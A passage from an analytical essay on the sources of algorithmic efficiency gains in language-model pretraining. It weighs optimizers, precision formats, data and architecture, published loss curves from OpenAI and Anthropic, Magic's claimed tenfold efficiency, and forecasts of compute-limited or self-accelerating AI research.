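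The reconstructed total of 3,360 doesn't seem to include any gain from the optimizer. Gundlach and colleagues used AdamW for the LSTMs and both generations of transformers in their main comparison. The factor of 2.6 for everything else is also close to 1.33 (the four older components) times 2 (mixture of experts). Adding AdamW as an independent gain would raise the total to about 5,600, and the optimizer would account for 6% of the doublings.

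Muon came too late to have much effect on either headline rate. The 2024 estimate ends before Muon was introduced, and most large models still used AdamW in 2025. If Muon's token speedup is 1.1 to 1.4, as most of the better comparisons suggest, adopting it is worth one to four months of progress at a rate of 3 times a year, or at most a little over two months at 6 times a year. A developer can make that switch only once. The measured trend would therefore slow very little if optimizers stopped improving, provided the other sources of progress continued. In the nanoGPT speedrun, too, architecture contributed more than optimizers.

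### Better data against better model recipes

Ablations on a fixed text collection cannot measure the value of better text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that compared data and model recipes directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text collection, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two with compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

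At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest model recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the newest data cut it by a factor of 12. These are efficiency gains of 1.24 times a year for recipes and 1.51 times a year for data. The recipe figure covers architecture, initialization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer, so if all four helped, the optimizer's share must be smaller than the recipe figure.

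The two gains also overlap. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement over six years, but the combined improvement was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The experimenters tuned few settings other than the learning rate. Their benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favor datasets of carefully filtered web pages. Tests of coding or mathematics might rank the datasets differently.

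They warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and preventing memory and communication bottlenecks. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) likewise disputes the idea that architecture research is mostly a search for tweaks that lower the loss slightly. Data filtering could also matter less at the frontier, because a large model has room to learn from text that would waste a small one's capacity.

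### Where precision appears in the accounts

Lower precision can even reduce algorithmic efficiency when efficiency is measured in operations. If a four-bit run ends with a loss 1% higher than a BF16 run with the same number of parameters and tokens, it is less efficient by this measure, even if training finishes sooner.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes puts this kind of gain in a category of its own. He divides progress into five parts:

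- **The core learning algorithm**, including architecture and optimizers. He estimates that everything after the transformer and its correct tuning has added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer context**, meaning methods that let a model handle long texts. He does not put a number on these.
- **Optimizations** for particular hardware, including quantization and faster software, whose gains have a ceiling.
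- **Data**, including text written by experts and distillation.
- **New abilities**, such as reasoning and the use of images, which he does not count as efficiency.

The first part therefore includes optimizers, many smaller changes, and mixture of experts, which he credits with a factor of 2 to 3. Precision falls under the third part, where he warns about double counting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about 4 times a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes software work that is also counted as growth in compute, such as restoring chip utilization after a move to a larger cluster. A reader's list of large training runs supports the idea that much of this work only maintains utilization, which stayed between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025.

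Byrnes checks his account against nanochat's roughly 600-fold cost saving over GPT-2, which he breaks down as follows:

| Source | Factor | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Core learning algorithm | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |

He chose these factors to show that the total is plausible, and did not measure them. But they show how much the result depends on the measure used. Most of the last row, including any gain from precision, would appear in a measure of cost but not in a count of operations. If a measure of cost credited precision with the 1.59-times speedup that NVIDIA measured for NVFP4 over BF16, it would add 0.67 doublings, or about five months of progress at 3 times a year, but it would add nothing if it counted that speedup as better hardware.

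### Whether small experiments miss the optimizer's real value

For architecture, a 3.6-million-parameter model is the wrong place to look for gains that grow with scale. The LSTM comparison is the best example, and mixture of experts may be another. Gundlach and colleagues give mixture of experts a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 times at 10²² operations and 20 times at 10²⁰. These estimates disagree, but both studies found that the advantage grows with compute.

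Forethought, a research organization, also calculates how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had not grown. It uses an earlier version of the Gundlach study, which gave a higher total. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the compute levels developers used. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would still have come from the transformer.

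Optimizer gains have not shown the same growth. When Gundlach and colleagues scaled up transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW, the loss fell with nearly the same exponent for both. Larger studies of Muon disagree on whether its speedup holds steady or shrinks as models get larger, but few show it growing. Any architecture gain that grows with scale also reduces the optimizer's share of the total.

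The SGD test is weak evidence about large runs because its largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and training with SGD was less stable. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the 1.67 figure being accurate. If AdamW's true advantage at 2023 scale were 10 times, it would account for 3.3 of the 14.4 doublings, or 23%, and the trend without it would still be about 2.4 times a year.

Better optimizers may have mattered more by making large training runs possible than by reducing the number of operations a run needs. Gundlach and colleagues measured SGD with batches of 64 passages of 128 tokens, or about 8,000 tokens, and found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 passages. Kaplan and colleagues' standard batch was about 32 times that limit. An optimizer that needs such small batches cannot keep thousands of chips busy, however few operations it uses. *Scaling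 is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that many optimizers, including simple SGD with momentum, fail at large scale, and that scaling only became possible with Adam. On this view, part of the optimizer's contribution is counted as growth in compute. A lack of better optimizers would then do more harm by limiting the size of training runs than by slowing the measured growth in efficiency.

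## Whether the remaining headroom supports efficiency forecasts

Even on generous assumptions, better optimizers alone could sustain past growth in algorithmic efficiency for only about a year and a half. The highest experimental estimate of what they could still add is 5.4, the factor by which full Gauss-Newton cut the number of training steps compared with SOAP. If a single source has to supply all the growth, its headroom lasts

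years = ln(headroom) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

The table uses two estimates of past growth: about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues found for newer models.

| Further gain | Factor | Lasts at 3× a year | Lasts at 6× a year | Reduces operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton over SOAP, at no extra cost per step | 5.4 | 18 months | 11 months | Yes |
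| Muon over AdamW, top of the likely range | 1.4 | 4 months | 2 months | Yes |
| NVFP4 over MXFP8, peak speed on a GB300 | 3 | 12 months | 7 months | No |
| NVFP4 over MXFP8, whole run measured by NVIDIA | 1.2 | 2 months | 1 month | No |

The first row is very optimistic, because Gauss-Newton reached that factor only with enormous batches and saved almost no tokens at ordinary batch sizes.

The last two rows matter only for forecasts of cost or training time, because both growth rates count operations. A cost forecast could combine a 5.4-fold optimizer gain with a threefold arithmetic gain, which would together cut the cost of training by a factor of 16. That would be enough to sustain a threefold annual fall in cost for two and a half years.

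Longer forecasts depend even more on other sources. Growing 3-fold a year for five years requires a 243-fold gain. If optimizers supplied a factor of 5.4, everything else would still have to supply a factor of 45. At 6-fold a year, the total gain is 7,776-fold, and everything else would have to supply a factor of 1,440. Sustained growth must therefore come mainly from architecture, data, later stages of training and gains that increase with scale.

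### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

Recent data from two leading companies suggest that pretraining as a whole is still improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not later stages such as reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls this measure log-perplexity, and Pachocki wants AI companies to use it to set common limits on development.

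The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from 40% to 47%.

Most of this fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The earlier period was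 unusually flat. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The companies used different test texts, so their losses are not directly comparable.

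Jared Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is strong testimony that efficiency is still growing, since he can see training records that outsiders can't. But his statement is about capabilities, which also depend on reinforcement learning and data, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from any one part of pretraining.

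Capabilities can improve a lot while the loss stays the same. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The reverse may have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll, neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that improving at this raises benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

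In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rise 52% as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, about half of capability growth could continue even if pretraining stopped improving. But optimizers and precision also affect training after pretraining. For example, Inkling 2 Small gained more from four-bit arithmetic in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

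### Explanations for the faster fall

None of the published curves plots loss against training compute, the chart Raschka (2026) would like to see in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Without it, nobody outside these companies can tell a more efficient recipe from a larger run. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much compute. OpenAI could have reached 0.76 with about 37 times the operations, a recipe about 37 times as efficient, or a combination of the two.

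As a rough estimate from the same fit, a 1.4-fold gain from an optimizer could lower a loss of 0.91 to about 0.895, and a 5.4-fold gain could lower it to about 0.84. In either case, other causes would account for more than half of the fall. But the fit is based on web text, and loss on code may respond differently to compute.

**Delayed research and larger runs.** On the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's curve mostly reflects a backlog. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use compute already available for a larger run. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for further scale-ups,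 since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

This explanation fits both the flat years and the sudden fall, and gw offers it as the default hypothesis. If it is right, the late efficiency gains are still real, but the rate since February is a poor guide to the future because a company can work through a backlog only once. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, a little over a third of the recent rate.

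Larger runs may also explain some of Anthropic's progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses a jump in the company's capability scores and notes that its Mythos model costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Such a jump in size brings forward progress that would have come later. This explanation is weaker for most Claude models, because Jared Kaplan also says that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

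AI systems might be helping researchers find better training methods. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, and Lorica writes that he expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. This prediction doesn't explain the 2026 data. Todd considers whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast, but doubts that this caused the jump.

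*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, gives another reason for doubt. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Reinforcement learning could explain the capability scores but not OpenAI's loss curve, because the loss is measured before that stage of training.

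Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 on a file of 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.95 per token. An uncorrected change could hide progress in the flat years, but it would not produce the steep fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

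The choice of test text matters too. Raschka expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code would do better on OpenAI's test even if its training recipe were no more efficient on other text.

These data don't isolate the effects of optimizers or precision. If OpenAI switched to a better optimizer, the improvement would be mixed with improvements from new data and architecture. If it switched to a lower-precision format and performed 1.5 times as many operations for the same money, the lower loss would look like the result of a bigger budget. To separate these effects, a company would have to publish scaling curves for recipes that differ only in the optimizer or the format.

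### Magic's tenfold claim

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), from the coding-model startup Magic, measures loss against compute. Magic reports that its recipe is more than 10 times as compute-efficient as those of leading open-weight base models. It trained models with nominal budgets of 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, fitted a curve to their losses, and used the curve to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each open model. It measured loss in bits per byte of text, which removes the effect of different tokenizers, and counted operations with the usual formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens.

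The table shows how many times more compute each open model used than Magic's recipe would need for the same loss.

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29× | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Recent research papers | 24× | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Solutions to private math problems | 72× | 127× | 58× | 15× |
| Math papers only | 12× | 21× | 16× | 22× |

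To make the comparison fair, Magic tested the models on its own code and on private code acquired from other startups. It also removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, so simple memorization is an unlikely explanation for the result. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the open models' scores.

The choice of training data is harder to rule out. Magic wants the best model for coding and AI research, and deliberately gives lower priority to subjects such as local news and sports, while the open models serve broader purposes. Small differences in loss correspond to large compute multipliers. On private code, Magic's loss fell from 0.246 to 0.194 bits per byte as compute rose a thousandfold. At that rate, making up for a 1% higher loss takes about a third more compute, and making up for a 10% higher loss takes about 16 times as much. If a developer's model predicts code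 10% worse because it was trained on less code, that alone could produce a tenfold multiplier.

Magic generated the math solutions with Kimi K3, which may introduce another bias. A model trained on similar machine-written reasoning would predict them more easily. This might explain why Nemotron 3 Ultra trails by only 15 times on them but by 35 times on research papers.

Magic also has a commercial interest in the result. It has far fewer chips than the largest companies and presents efficiency as its only way to compete with them. Some of the recipes it uses as baselines are no longer the best available. Magic cites gains over Kimi K2 of 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark. Dividing Magic's 31-fold advantage on code by these factors leaves roughly 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark, although the figures come from different tests.

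If even part of the claim is true, it is evidence that efficiency can grow a great deal without a major optimizer breakthrough. Magic attributes its progress to the multiplied gains from tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Thirty changes that each raised efficiency by 8% would together raise it by a factor of 10. Faster low-precision arithmetic adds nothing to this figure. Magic also warns that many changes that help tiny models, like those in the nanoGPT speedrun, do not help large ones.

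### Inventions that need large amounts of compute

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without additional chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, that this is harder to achieve than it might seem, because the benefits of the most valuable inventions appear only in large training runs.

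In tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago found that layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, together gave a gain equivalent to 3.5 times as much compute. They call such improvements compute-independent because they work at any scale. From a literature review, they estimated that compute-dependent inventions, mainly the transformer and its derivatives, gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more in large runs. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is also compute-dependent. It looked unimportant on the small models of 2019 but became valuable as models grew.

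By one estimate, compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. That share is too high for comparing sources of growth. Measured in doublings, the 50-fold gain from these inventions makes up 76% of the total, and the 3.5-fold gain from other inventions makes up 24%. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers tested only one small model size and relied on published work to decide which inventions depend on compute.

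Josephson argues that with a fixed supply of chips, researchers may be unable to find or confirm an advance comparable to the transformer. His argument does not assume a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency itself. Tom Davidson of Forethought has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal compute-dependent gains.

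If optimizers and precision stopped improving, Josephson's main conclusion would still hold, since it depends on inventions like the transformer. But losing those gains would matter more if compute stopped growing. AdamW's advantage over SGD hardly changes with scale in the available tests, so optimizers seem to be among the improvements that researchers can still find with limited compute. A further 5.4-fold gain would exceed the 3.5-fold gain from all three compute-independent improvements Josephson combined.

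Precision plays a larger part in one of Josephson's examples. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and he lists mixed-precision training among the reasons. If FP8 made DeepSeek's training 38% faster, as NVIDIA estimated, it accounts for about 13% of the 11-fold difference, measured in doublings. The mixture-of-experts design probably accounts for much more, since DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion.

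### How scale-dependent gains bias a forecast

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that gains which grow with compute make past progress a misleading guide, but thinks the bias is small. Forecasts of an explosion often depend on the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next round faster, but if r is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress.

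Scale-dependent gains can make r look too high. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. An analyst who measures the gain only after companies have scaled up would record the factor of 4. In an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, researchers would not get that extra gain from scaling.

Davidson thinks companies avoid most of this error because they compare recipes every few months. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the company records a gain of about 3 times. For an explosion forecast, it should instead run the 2026 recipe at the 2025 scale. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5 times. The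 correction removes about a sixth of the measured growth, so an r of 1.1 would fall below the threshold, to about 0.92, while an r of 1.5 would stay well above it.

These numbers are also made up, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones. His conclusion depends on his guess about how companies measure progress. It would not apply to the historical estimates that compare LSTMs with transformers after many years of scaling. The correction to those estimates could be much larger.

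The ratio r accounts for diminishing returns but not for a fixed ceiling. Davidson's chart of possible explosions extends beyond a millionfold improvement in software, or about 20 doublings. A 5.4-fold optimizer gain would supply 2.4 of them and a threefold arithmetic gain another 1.6, so most of an explosion that size would have to come from other inventions anyway. If optimizers provided about 5% of past growth, as the switch to AdamW may have, losing further optimizer gains would reduce an r of 1.1 to about 1.05. The forecast would change only if r were already very close to 1.

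### Algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat algorithmic progress as a product of experiments, which need compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. It doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and A grows according to

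dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency, A, eventually settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. If that ratio is 1 and experimental compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency also grows fourfold. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, efficiency growth also slows to twofold. Slower compute growth therefore reduces both training compute and the supply of new algorithms.

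The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections as of 2025, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. With this slowdown, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

The model is based on the assumption that compute, not the number or ability of researchers, limits progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Jared Kaplan gives the assumption some support by describing compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But the assumption could fail if AI systems became much better than people at choosing experiments.

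The model has no ceiling on efficiency. If β is 1 and experimental compute stops growing, efficiency rises by the same amount each year. An index that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year would reach 3 after two years and 4 after three, so annual growth slows from 100% to 50% to 33% but never stops.

An end to optimizer progress would barely affect this forecast. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5 times a year, though their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 37. If optimizer improvements provided 5% of the doublings in efficiency, and they stopped with nothing to replace them, efficiency growth would fall to 3.3 times a year. With training compute growing 4.5 times a year, the time horizon would double every 7.2 months instead of 7.

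An end to precision gains could matter more, because it would slow the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's planned spending into operations by assuming that operations per dollar will keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Smaller number formats probably contributed to that improvement. NVIDIA credits them with a factor of 16 over ten years of chip progress, or about 1.32 a year. If losing that contribution reduced compute growth from 4.5 to 3.4 times a year, the model's time horizon would double every 8.6 months. This is a high estimate, since lower precision speeds up whole training runs much less than it raises the peak speeds NVIDIA reports.
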